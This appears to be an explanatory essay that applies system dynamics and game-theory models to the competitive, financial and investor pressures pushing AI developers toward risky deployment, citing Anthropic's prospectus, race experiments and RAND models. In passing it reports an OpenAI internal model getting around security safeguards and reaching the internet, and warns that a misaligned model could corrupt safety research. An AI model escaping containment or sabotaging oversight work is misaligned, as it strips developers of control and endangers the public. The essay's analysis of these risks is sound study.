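# Modeling the feedback loops that push AI developers toward risky deployment

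## What system dynamics is and why it might apply to AI companies

System dynamics is a method of simulating how a system changes over time from its stocks, flows, feedback loops and delays. Managers first used it to understand factories, and researchers have since applied it to fisheries, public health and climate policy. It might help explain why the people who run AI companies keep building their technology faster while warning that it could do grave harm.

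In autumn 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Claude's maker Anthropic, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). One of his reasons was that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next AI. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Six weeks later Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing, which warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology the company sells (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In the same document, Anthropic disclosed roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power and claimed that it will lose to its rivals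 unless its models take over the work of improving models (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). In November the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. METR did that work between August and October, so much of the speed-up probably came before the September pledges, and the estimate does not show that anyone broke them.

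The companies also slowed some of their own work. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that at the end of November, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using any model that "advances the frontier" in research on making models more capable. Both companies acknowledged that they lose ground to competitors by slowing down.

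### Structure or character

The hypothesis is that people at AI companies deploy risky systems more because of the structure they work in than because of their character. This structure consists of what investors pay for, what rivals do next, and which results are visible within a quarter and which take years to appear. If the hypothesis is right, different people in the same positions would do much the same.

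Some employees of these companies describe their position in these terms. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability) wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The number of signatories later reached 1,386. Their statement is weak evidence because employees have an interest in blaming their situation rather than themselves. An experiment gives somewhat better support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. Their choices varied with the opponent's previous move and with who was ahead, and those who lagged chose the unsafe option more often. Risk preferences may explain part of this pattern but not all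 of it, and people playing an idealized game are in a very different position from executives who answer to a board.

Amodei leans the other way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. A careful company can start what he calls a race to the top: candidates take a job because of a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then copy it. But he conceded that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replied that Anthropic thereby draws others into both the race to the top and the race to advance AI. Both writers describe feedback loops in which one company's conduct changes how others behave, which in turn affects that company. They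 disagree about whether the loop that spreads caution is stronger than the one that spreads haste.

Some readings are less charitable. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, said that if the companies did not slow down voluntarily, their September pledges would look like a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favor the dominant firms. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning it.

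One weakness of the structural hypothesis is that it can explain almost anything after the fact. To be useful, it has to rule something out. If it is right, companies with similar rivals, investors and information should not differ widely for years in their safety effort (the money, staff, computing power and time they spend on making systems safe and testing them). If they do, character matters more than the hypothesis allows. The delays of autumn 2026 already count against any version in which executives have no choice.

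### Where the method came from

Jay Forrester studied a smaller puzzle of the same kind in the 1950s. He was an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had worked on automatic control devices during the Second World War and then led the building of an early digital computer. In 1956 he moved to MIT's school of management. Managers at General Electric could not understand why employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell in a three-year cycle that the wider economy did not explain. Forrester worked through the plants' hiring and layoff rules by hand, one period after another, and found that the rules produced the swings even if no manager wanted them.

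Jay Forrester set out the method in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961). He applied it to cities in *Urban Dynamics* (1969), after working with a former mayor of Boston, and to the world economy in *World Dynamics* (1971). The model in *World Dynamics* was the starting point for *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study of growth on a finite planet.

### Stocks, flows, loops and delays

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the rate at which it fills or drains. The water in a bathtub is a stock, and the tap and the drain are flows. If the tap delivers 10 liters a minute and the drain takes 8, the water rises by 2 liters a minute. If the tap slows to 9, the water still rises. Similarly, a company's stock of systems in use that nobody has adequately tested keeps growing as long as the company releases systems faster than it tests them, even if it releases fewer each year.

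A causal link connects two quantities and is either positive or negative. It is positive if increasing the cause makes the effect larger than it would otherwise have been, as when more practice improves piano playing. It is negative if increasing the cause makes the effect smaller, as when a thicker coat reduces heat loss. Both definitions compare the effect with what it would otherwise have been, not with its earlier level, since a stock can keep rising after its inflow falls. For example, turning down the tap while a bath fills leaves it less full than it would have been, though fuller than it was.

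Links that close into a circle form a feedback loop. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change in any of its parts. For example, savings earn interest, which is added to the savings, so the next year's interest is larger. A balancing loop counteracts a change. When a room gets cold, a thermostat switches the heating on, then switches it off once the room is warm. The gain of a loop is how strongly a change in a quantity feeds back to that same quantity, measured here per year. Savings at 5 percent interest have a gain of 0.05 per year.

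Take a reinforcing loop with a gain of 0.7 a year. If S is the stock, its growth at any moment is

dS/dt = 0.7 × S, which gives S(t) = S(0) × e^(0.7t).

The stock doubles when e^(0.7t) equals 2, that is, after 0.693 / 0.7 = 0.99 years, or about one year. Starting from 1, it stands near 2 after one year, 4 after two, 8 after three and 33 after five. (Adding 70 percent once, at the end of the year, would give only 1.7. The rest comes from growth on growth within the year.)

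Now a balancing loop with a gain of the same size. A company has 100 trained safety testers and wants 200, and it hires in proportion to the shortfall:

d(gap)/dt = −0.7 × gap.

The gap halves every 0.99 years, whatever its size. The company has about 150 testers after one year, 175 after two and 188 after three. The number of testers approaches 200 more and more slowly because the pressure to hire weakens as the gap closes.

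A delay is the time between a cause and its effect within a loop, and it can make a balancing loop overshoot its target. If a shower has a long pipe and the water is cold, you may turn the handle, feel no change, turn it further, and be scalded half a minute later. Suppose the company hires according to the gap as it stood some time ago. With a gain of 0.7 a year and a delay of up to about six months, the number of testers still climbs smoothly to 200. With a longer delay, it overshoots and swings back, and beyond about 2.2 years each swing is larger than the last. These limits depend on the product of gain and delay (about 0.37 for the first overshoot and about 1.57 for growing swings), so responding more strongly to old information makes the loop less stable.

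### Reading a causal loop diagram

A causal loop diagram is a drawing of variables and signed arrows that shows loops but cannot be run. To read one, pick a variable, suppose that it rises, and follow the arrows around until you return to it. Here is a loop between two companies, A and B:

A's pace of release → (+) B's fear of falling behind → (−) B's testing time → (−) B's pace of release → (+) A's fear of falling behind → (−) A's testing time → (−) A's pace of release

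If A releases faster, B grows more afraid, tests for less time and releases faster, and then A does the same. The loop is reinforcing because A's initial increase in speed leads to a further increase. A quicker way to classify a loop is to count its negative links. Each one reverses the direction of the change, and two reversals cancel, so a loop with an even number of negative links (or none) is reinforcing and a loop with an odd number is balancing. This loop has four negative links. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same loop in prose, ending with every company investing less in safety than it would prefer while their relative positions hardly change. Reinforcing loops also amplify decreases. If A slows down, B has less to fear and can test for longer, which is roughly what Amodei hopes for.

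A second loop runs through accidents:

untested systems in use → (+) accidents → (+) public concern → (+) required testing → (−) untested systems in use

It has one negative link, so it is balancing.

A diagram of a reinforcing loop and a balancing loop does not show which one is stronger. A rabbit colony, for example, has a reinforcing loop through births and a balancing loop through deaths. With 0.7 births and 0.5 deaths per rabbit per year, the colony grows at a rate of 0.2 a year and doubles in about three and a half years. With 0.9 deaths per rabbit, it halves in the same time, although the diagram is identical. The stronger loop can also change over time while the diagram stays the same. Word of mouth makes sales of a new product take off, and sales later fall because fewer people are left who do not own one. Finding out what happens requires a simulation model, in which the same structure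 is written as equations with numbers and a computer calculates the results in small time steps.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies this caution to the loop in which better AI makes AI research more productive and so yields better AI: "The existence of a feedback structure supplies no growth law by itself." Limited computing power, slow experiments and diminishing returns may all hold the loop back. The loop is hard to quantify, even with unusual access. METR's doubling is a central estimate, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if one includes other developers' models. Outsiders can do little to narrow the range because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted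 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### How it differs from game theory

Most formal work on AI races uses game theory, which specifies the players, their options and how much they value each outcome, then works out each player's best choice given what the others choose. Suppose two companies would both prefer that everyone test for six months, but each does better by testing for two, whatever the other does. Game theory predicts that both will test for two months, despite their shared preference for six.

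A system dynamics model of the same companies starts from the rule that people appear to follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every half year each company looks at how long the other last tested and allows itself 10 percent less time. If both start at six months, testing falls to 5.4 months, then 4.9, then 4.4, and to just under four after two years, although nobody computed a best choice or aimed at four months. The model shows how testing time changes from one date to the next, and it can be used to explore what happens if the companies learn of each other's testing sooner or if untested systems accumulate.

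The drawback is that the modeler has to find a basis for the rules, and people may drop them when circumstances change. A company that habitually cuts testing today may stop doing so once a law makes it liable, and a model with the habit built in would not show the change. Game theory handles this better because it derives the new choice from the new payoffs. The two approaches also overlap. Evolutionary game theory lets strategies spread or die out over time, and a small model of that type reproduced the behavior in the race experiment from a handful of if-then strategies, which are effectively decision rules. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that existing models of AI development concentrate on winner-takes-all races and neglect the social setting, such as what users expect and how closely regulators watch. A system dynamics model can include these factors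 easily, perhaps too easily, because every added link needs a numerical value.

### What counts as risky deployment

Risky deployment means releasing a system, or using it inside the company, before its dangers are adequately understood or controlled. What counts as adequate is a matter of judgment, and developers and their critics will disagree about it. A company that releases an unexamined system has deployed it riskily even if no harm follows.

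Internal use belongs in the definition because a system can do damage without reaching a customer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst incidents, including the break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic explained one reason in its prospectus. Its models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could corrupt the work meant to catch it. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A system dynamics model that counted only public releases would show that change as a fall in risk, even though some of the risk had shifted to internal use.

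Four pressures push developers toward risky deployment. Rivals' releases make developers reluctant to spend another month on testing. Investors' money pays for computing contracts that only fast-growing revenue can justify. Benchmark scores and usage figures crowd out safety goals, which are harder to measure. Skilled staff, and now the research labor of AI systems, shift toward making models more capable, which speeds up the next round of development. Accidents, law and public concern counteract these pressures, often after a long delay. The strength of each feedback loop and the delay before the restraints take effect determine whether an intervention has a lasting effect or the rest of the system undoes it.

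## How competition between developers reduces safety effort

When one company's release leads a rival to test less and release sooner, the first company comes under the same pressure. How far this rivalry loop goes depends on how strongly each company responds. Suppose company A brings a release forward by 10 days, and each company then responds to the other's moves by bringing its own release forward half as far. B moves 5 days, A another 2.5, B another 1.25, and so on, until A is about 13 days early and B about 7. The loop amplifies the original change but eventually settles. If each company matched the other's moves in full, both would keep going until they had no testing left to cut.

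The feedback loop has little effect if any one of its links is weak. Executives may worry about a rival's release but keep to their testing schedule. Or they may cut testing without releasing any sooner, because they were waiting for computing power anyway.

### Models of a race for one prize

Economists have modeled patent races since the 1970s and found that competition can speed up innovation and tempt firms to move early. Models of AI races add a tradeoff between speed and safety. An early example is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. According to Tan's summary in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the paper argues that intense competition drives companies or states to lower their safety standards to go faster.

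Ten years later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) asked in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* how the number of competitors changes this trade-off. The firms in their model race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed. In an invented example, a lone firm with 100 units might put 40 into speed, while four firms with 25 units each might put in 15 each, for a total of 60. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

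One plausible reason competition reduces safety effort is that a firm's precautions help only if that firm wins. If ten firms are equally likely to win, each firm's safety work has a one-in-ten chance of mattering, while extra speed improves its odds against all nine others.

The model also finds that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm may as well try to win because the others are racing and a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part. This would explain why executives warn of disaster while spending billions on development. It would also explain why they call for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the need to keep pace. This explanation of the September pledges is more charitable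 than David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, though both could be true.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It can also lower the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms, but it raises that risk once the number of firms passes the critical size. This is probably because a firm with few rivals has a good prize to protect, so it spends the extra money on both speed and safety. In a crowded race, competing is a bad gamble that each firm takes because the others will, and it spends the extra money mostly on trying to be first.

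The crowding result assumes that the industry's total resources are fixed. In practice, a new competitor usually brings its own investors, so entry increases both the number of firms and the industry's total resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat these as separate changes with different effects. They also find that when one firm credibly commits to going slowly, its competitors slow down too, so the rivalry loop can also slow development. The delays of autumn 2026 are a poor test of this finding because OpenAI's delay followed its own security failure.

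### Would a big enough disaster deter anyone?

It seems natural that if the possible disaster were bad enough, companies would hold back. Tan argues that they would not, because each company suffers the disaster whether it deploys first or second. The argument needs only two equations, one for the company that deploys AGI first and one for the company that follows:

First = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

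Second = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

V is the value of a working AGI, S the share of it that goes to the second company, π the probability that the AGI is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each company, and I the cost of deploying. The disaster term, (1 − π) × D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a company compares them.

Suppose V is 100, S is zero, π is 0.6, D is 200 and I is 10. Deploying first is worth 60 − 80 − 10 = −30 and deploying second is worth −80, so going first is better by 50. If D, the harm from a disaster, rises to 1,000, the values become −350 and −400, and going first is still better by 50.

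In this example, a company would rather go first if AGI is worth more than about 17, although the gamble is justified in its own right only if AGI is worth more than 150. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". Raising D to 1,000 raises the upper limit to about 683 but doesn't change the lower one, so the region widens as the danger grows. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, the side that waits survives as long as the other side also waits, so the harm from war counts only against striking.

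The cancellation is correct as algebra, but it depends on the company expecting its rival to deploy even if it waits, as the rival does in Tan's model. If the company expected the rival to hold back, it would compare −30 with zero and hold back too. Anywhere in the suicide region, two companies that trusted each other to wait would have no reason to deploy. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found a stable cooperative outcome like this when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that they describe the choice before a race begins, whereas once it is under way each side assumes the other will accelerate. If so, the disagreement is about whether companies trust each other to wait, and the size of the disaster matters a great deal to companies that do.

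The cancellation also requires that waiting does not make the eventual system safer. That is hard to reconcile with another part of the model, where π rises with time spent on safety research. Suppose the rival needs another year, and π rises from 0.6 to 0.75 in that time. Coming second then carries an expected disaster loss of 0.25 × D instead of 0.4 × D, and the advantage of going first falls from 50 to 50 − 0.15 × D. If D is more than about 333, the company does better by waiting. The argument therefore weakens as the gap between the competitors grows.

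Finally, Tan's argument requires the winner to take nearly all the value. In the original example, if the second company gets 40 percent, a company prefers to go first only when AGI is worth more than about 83. With an equal split, it never prefers to go first. Frontier developers currently sell competing models side by side, so the argument fits a decisive final system better than an ordinary product release. An ordinary release can also bring lawsuits or lost customers for the company responsible, and its rival does not share those costs, so they do not cancel out.

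### What people did in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave under this sort of pressure. They recruited participants online and paired them as competing companies; their main analysis covers 338 people. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players split the prize.

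Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more in each round. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But a player who won or tied risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The risk was a cap multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. The cap was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a cap of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

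The researchers preregistered two main predictions: that people would play more safely under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, and that their general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often under both caps. The researchers then added the 10 percent group, which differed modestly from the other two. The test statistics indicate more Unsafe play in this group, as one would expect, although the researchers wrote the opposite in a figure caption.

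The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after these null results. In the clearest finding, among participants who had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent was associated with roughly 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next (a coefficient of 0.607). An increase of that size would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent. But the researchers' preregistered model gives a coefficient of 0.282, which is less than half as large and just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

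The evidence on the effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe (p = 0.048). If the analysis leaves out what participants did in the first round, the effect is smaller and no longer significant. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients add up to a slight effect in the opposite direction, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

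Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated populations of players who followed simple rules. Some always played Safe, some always played Unsafe, and the rest opened with one of the two and then copied their opponent's last move. Two copiers who open with the same move repeat it for the whole race. If one opens with Safe and the other with Unsafe, they swap moves every round. Early choices can therefore have lasting effects even if everyone follows the same rule afterward. The simulation matched the data best when success had very little influence on which rules spread. This suggests that much of the participants' behavior was noise.

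A game like this makes one link in the loop more believable, which is that ordinary people seem to respond to an opponent's risk-taking with risks of their own, even when they alone bear any loss and have no special taste for gambling. It cannot show that competition made them reckless, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group without one. A modeler also can't use a coefficient from anonymous strangers playing about nine rounds to estimate how strongly OpenAI reacts to Google. Unlike a move in the game, a company's decision can harm people who never agreed to take part. Two players who both chose Unsafe also earned more per round than two who both chose Safe, so they had less reason to regret the race than real developers might.

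### Rivals and safety policy at Anthropic

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. A rival's progress can loosen Anthropic's commitment. Axios reported in 2026 that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. In the revised policy, as quoted in Armageddon Prose's *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*, Anthropic promises to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

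Under this clause, a competitor's release doesn't affect Anthropic's promise to delay as long as its leaders think they are well ahead. The promise lapses once they judge that the lead has gone. If two evenly matched companies both had such a clause, neither would have promised to wait, even though the pressure to hurry is greatest in an even race. A reasonable argument for the clause is that a careful company that stops while a careless one continues may not prevent much harm. A company can also wait without having promised to, as Anthropic did when it put off its next pre-training run in November.

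*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how the wish to be careful can become a reason to race. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before publishing the letter. Zarkesh grants that Anthropic's founders were sincere. But people who believe their company is likelier than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises that do so. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked letting the company fall behind.

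According to Zarkesh, Anthropic's leaders were at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. They then meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to think it desirable to push toward AI that improves itself. Zarkesh also attributes two policy changes to competition. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause capabilities work unilaterally under certain conditions. It had also decided to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not keep customers' data, but reversed that decision.

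Tan gives this line of thought a formula. If a company believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability π(self) and a rival's with only π(rival), going first gains it an extra

D × (π(self) − π(rival)).

Tan calls this the "saviour premium". In the earlier example, if the company puts its own probability at 0.6 and the rival's at 0.5, the premium is 20 when D is 200 and 100 when D is 1,000. The latter is twice what the company stands to gain from the prize. So the people who most fear a disaster can have the strongest reason to hurry. Going first does reduce the danger if they are right about their rival and the rival really will deploy. But several companies can believe this at once, and at most one of them can be the safest. Tan finds similar reasoning in Elon Musk's case for founding xAI and Sam Altman's case for OpenAI's releases.

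The belief may also be hard to give up. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic has an institutional incentive to think badly of its competitors, because the more charitably its staff view them, the harder it is to justify their own speed. This adds a second reinforcing loop, in which distrust leads a company to push ahead, its rivals feel the pressure and cut corners, and their conduct then seems to confirm the distrust. A gesture of good faith could reverse this loop. Zarkesh considers OpenAI's decision to publish closely guarded measurements of how well its models predict text to be such a gesture, because OpenAI had no assurance that competitors would do the same.

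Amodei, by contrast, argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. He presents the race to the top as a middle way. Together with the point in his November essay that the risks depend on how developers build AI, this is a good argument for having a careful company in the race. It does less to show whether that company needs to lead, which is the question Zarkesh presses.

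Other testimony is mixed. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after four months, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected it to, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. Much like Zarkesh, Fortune (2026) described the theory behind the company's approach as the belief that no rival will act as responsibly. It also reported that two current employees had publicly confirmed some of Coxon's claims. Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to a later Fortune (2026) article.

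Zarkesh writes with inside knowledge and credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. Still, the letter is one former employee's account of why colleagues acted as they did. The policy changes are documented, but factors other than competition may have contributed to them. Tan's main example from OpenAI has the same problem. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of very advanced AI, in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. This does not show how much testing the next model received, or whether a rival's release was the cause.

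### When competition raises safety investment

Competition can also increase safety effort. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled a market in which one developer supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for their customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. An agency can make such accidents rarer by paying for more safety training.

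Tsoy found that the competing firms generally invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximize the industry's profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from the others. The agency counts that business as a gain, while for the industry as a whole it is only a transfer. In one version of the model, with five firms selling fairly similar products, each firm's model receives about 50 percent more safety investment than the industry would choose. (This takes a value of 0.5 for how easily customers can substitute one product for another, and assumes that doubling the safety data halves the accident costs that training can remove.)

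In this model, competing firms invest more in safety than coordinated firms would, but that does not mean that adding competitors makes products safer. Under the same assumptions, going from two firms to five reduces the safety investment each firm would choose by about 17 percent, because each earns less and has less to protect. With enough firms, the developer's own investment can make up for this, since one improvement to the shared AI model benefits all of its customers and the developer can charge each of them for it. In the simplified version that Tsoy solves, firms do not respond to each other's safety spending, so one firm's caution does not lead another to be more careful.

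The results differ from those of the race models mainly because of how safety work affects the firm that does it. In a race for AGI, safety work slows a developer down, and much of its benefit goes to everyone, including competitors. For a travel agency, it prevents accidents that the agency itself would pay for, and the model includes no race it could lose by taking longer. In both cases, competition strengthens the incentive to do what beats rivals, which is to be fast in the race and reliable in the chatbot market.

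Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and, in the main model, competition between developers. The model's single developer, which represents a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, may still invest too little in safety because it captures only part of the value its safety work has for customers. Real developers have this weak incentive and also face competition. Their business customers will notice a chatbot that insults people or invents refund policies, but can hardly check whether the company spent two weeks or six months looking for rare and severe failures. A developer could therefore make its products more reliable every year while cutting the tests that matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

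## How investment and revenue raise the pressure to release

Even a developer with no rivals would have a reason to release early, because it needs money to build its next model. This creates a reinforcing loop in which a better model attracts customers and investors, their money buys computing power, and the developer uses it to train a still better model.

Anthropic's prospectus gives figures for most of these links, though only for one company. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's revenue rose 1,300 percent to $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. In the same six months, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion, about 60 percent of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. A company that stopped developing models and sold the ones it had would have kept most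 of that $9.7 billion, at least until its rivals overtook it.

In the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, more than in the first half of the year, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. But quarterly growth slowed to 45 percent, from roughly 150 percent the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to models that users disliked and to an impressive rival from OpenAI, though the season may have played a part. If that is right, customers respond within a quarter to how good a model is compared with its rivals.

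Investors add far more money than customers do. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, raised a record $75 billion when it listed its shares in June 2026. Anthropic broke that record in November by raising $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its offer price of $83 a share was above the range it had proposed and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). That was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so buyers were paying mainly for future growth. The shares closed 17 percent higher on their first day, while US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Parekh expects OpenAI to list in 2027 (*AI*, 2026).

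Turning money into computing power takes years. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, gives construction times of 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centers and 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants. Developers therefore have to commit to computing power long before they know what they will be able to sell.

### Bills that come due whether or not a model is ready

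At least $475 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments are for cloud services, according to Kahn, and most of the rest are for chip leases. Anthropic owes much of the cloud money no matter how much customers use its services, but its customers have committed to little. About 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, roughly 2 percent of its cloud commitments. It told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay its bills, and that it expects its growth rate to decline.

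Commitments like these make a delay more expensive. Suppose a new model would bring in $10 million a month and need $4 million of computing power to run. If the company rents computing power as it goes, a month of extra testing costs it $6 million, because it saves the rent. If it has already committed to paying for the computing power and has no other use for it, the month costs the full $10 million. A company that has ordered ten times as much capacity, for ten times as many expected customers, loses ten times as much for each month of delay.

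Despite these commitments, Anthropic could delay its next model without going bankrupt. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow before the listing. (Its reported loss of about $80 billion arose because notes it had issued rose in value along with its stock.) Three months without any revenue would have cost it about $17 billion at the third-quarter rate, and it could keep selling its existing models during a delay. Anthropic also put off its next pre-training run within about two weeks of going public. For now, the commitments put pressure on the company mostly because they assume growth. The pressure will increase if the payments come due faster than revenue grows.

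Shareholders add to the pressure. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure to keep offering better models to justify their valuations. But ordinary shareholders don't have the votes to make Anthropic hurry. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. The company also has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI.

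These arrangements protect Anthropic's leaders from dismissal but not from a falling share price, which would make it more expensive to raise money and reduce the value of any shares that employees own. Wanting to avoid such a fall may already influence what the company tells investors. One critic, Mowshowitz, reads the prospectus as an attempt to sound like a normal company by playing down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, some investors bought shares without expecting such sacrifices, and a later slowdown would disappoint them more.

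### When a lead grows by itself

The capital loop may also turn a small lead into a large one. In Tobias Sytsma's RAND model, the leader and follower are whole economies rather than companies. The model tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI technology is, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Each gap is a difference in natural logarithms, so zero means parity and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold if the gap doubles again.

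Suppose first that hardware is plentiful and that any initial head start has ended. With x for the technology gap and z for the deployment gap, the model reduces to two equations:

dx/dt = β × z − a × x

dz/dt = ρ × x − b × z

Here β measures how much the leader learns from deployment, since systems in wide use produce data and experience that improve the technology. ρ measures how much better technology increases deployment. The technology gap decays at rate a as the follower imitates the leader, and the deployment gap decays at rate b as the leader's market fills up and the follower adopts AI too. (Sytsma writes the decay rates as negative numbers, λx and λz.)

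The technology gap grows when β × z is larger than a × x, which means that z/x must be above a/β. The deployment gap grows when ρ × x is larger than b × z, so z/x must be below ρ/b. Both can grow together only if a/β is smaller than ρ/b, or

β × ρ > a × b.

For both gaps to grow at once, the product of the two cross-effects must exceed the product of the two decay rates. If it is smaller, the two gaps cannot both grow, whatever their sizes, and the lead fades. The condition does not require self-improving AI; the technology gap would shrink on its own.

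Sytsma gives illustrative values for several cases. In the "development flywheel", the cross-effects β and ρ are both 0.9 and both decay rates are 0.2. The lead grows because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 exceeds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the two gaps are equal, each grows at a rate of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 a year and doubles in about a year. In the "scaling wall" case, the leader learns little from deployment and leads decay quickly. The product of the cross-effects, 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, is less than the product of the decay rates, 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the lead eventually halves about every four years.

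Scarce hardware changes the condition. The leader can learn only from systems it has the machines to run, so the hardware gap, h, takes the place of the deployment gap. If investment responds quickly to productivity, the equations become

dx/dt = β × h − a × x

dh/dt = μ × (x + h) − c × h

where μ is the rate at which higher income turns into more hardware and c is the rate at which the hardware gap decays. By the same reasoning as before, and as long as μ is smaller than c, the lead grows if

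β × μ > a × (c − μ).

In the flywheel case, μ is 0.1 and c is 0.2. The lead still grows, because 0.09 exceeds 0.02, but the gaps take about four and a half years to double instead of one.

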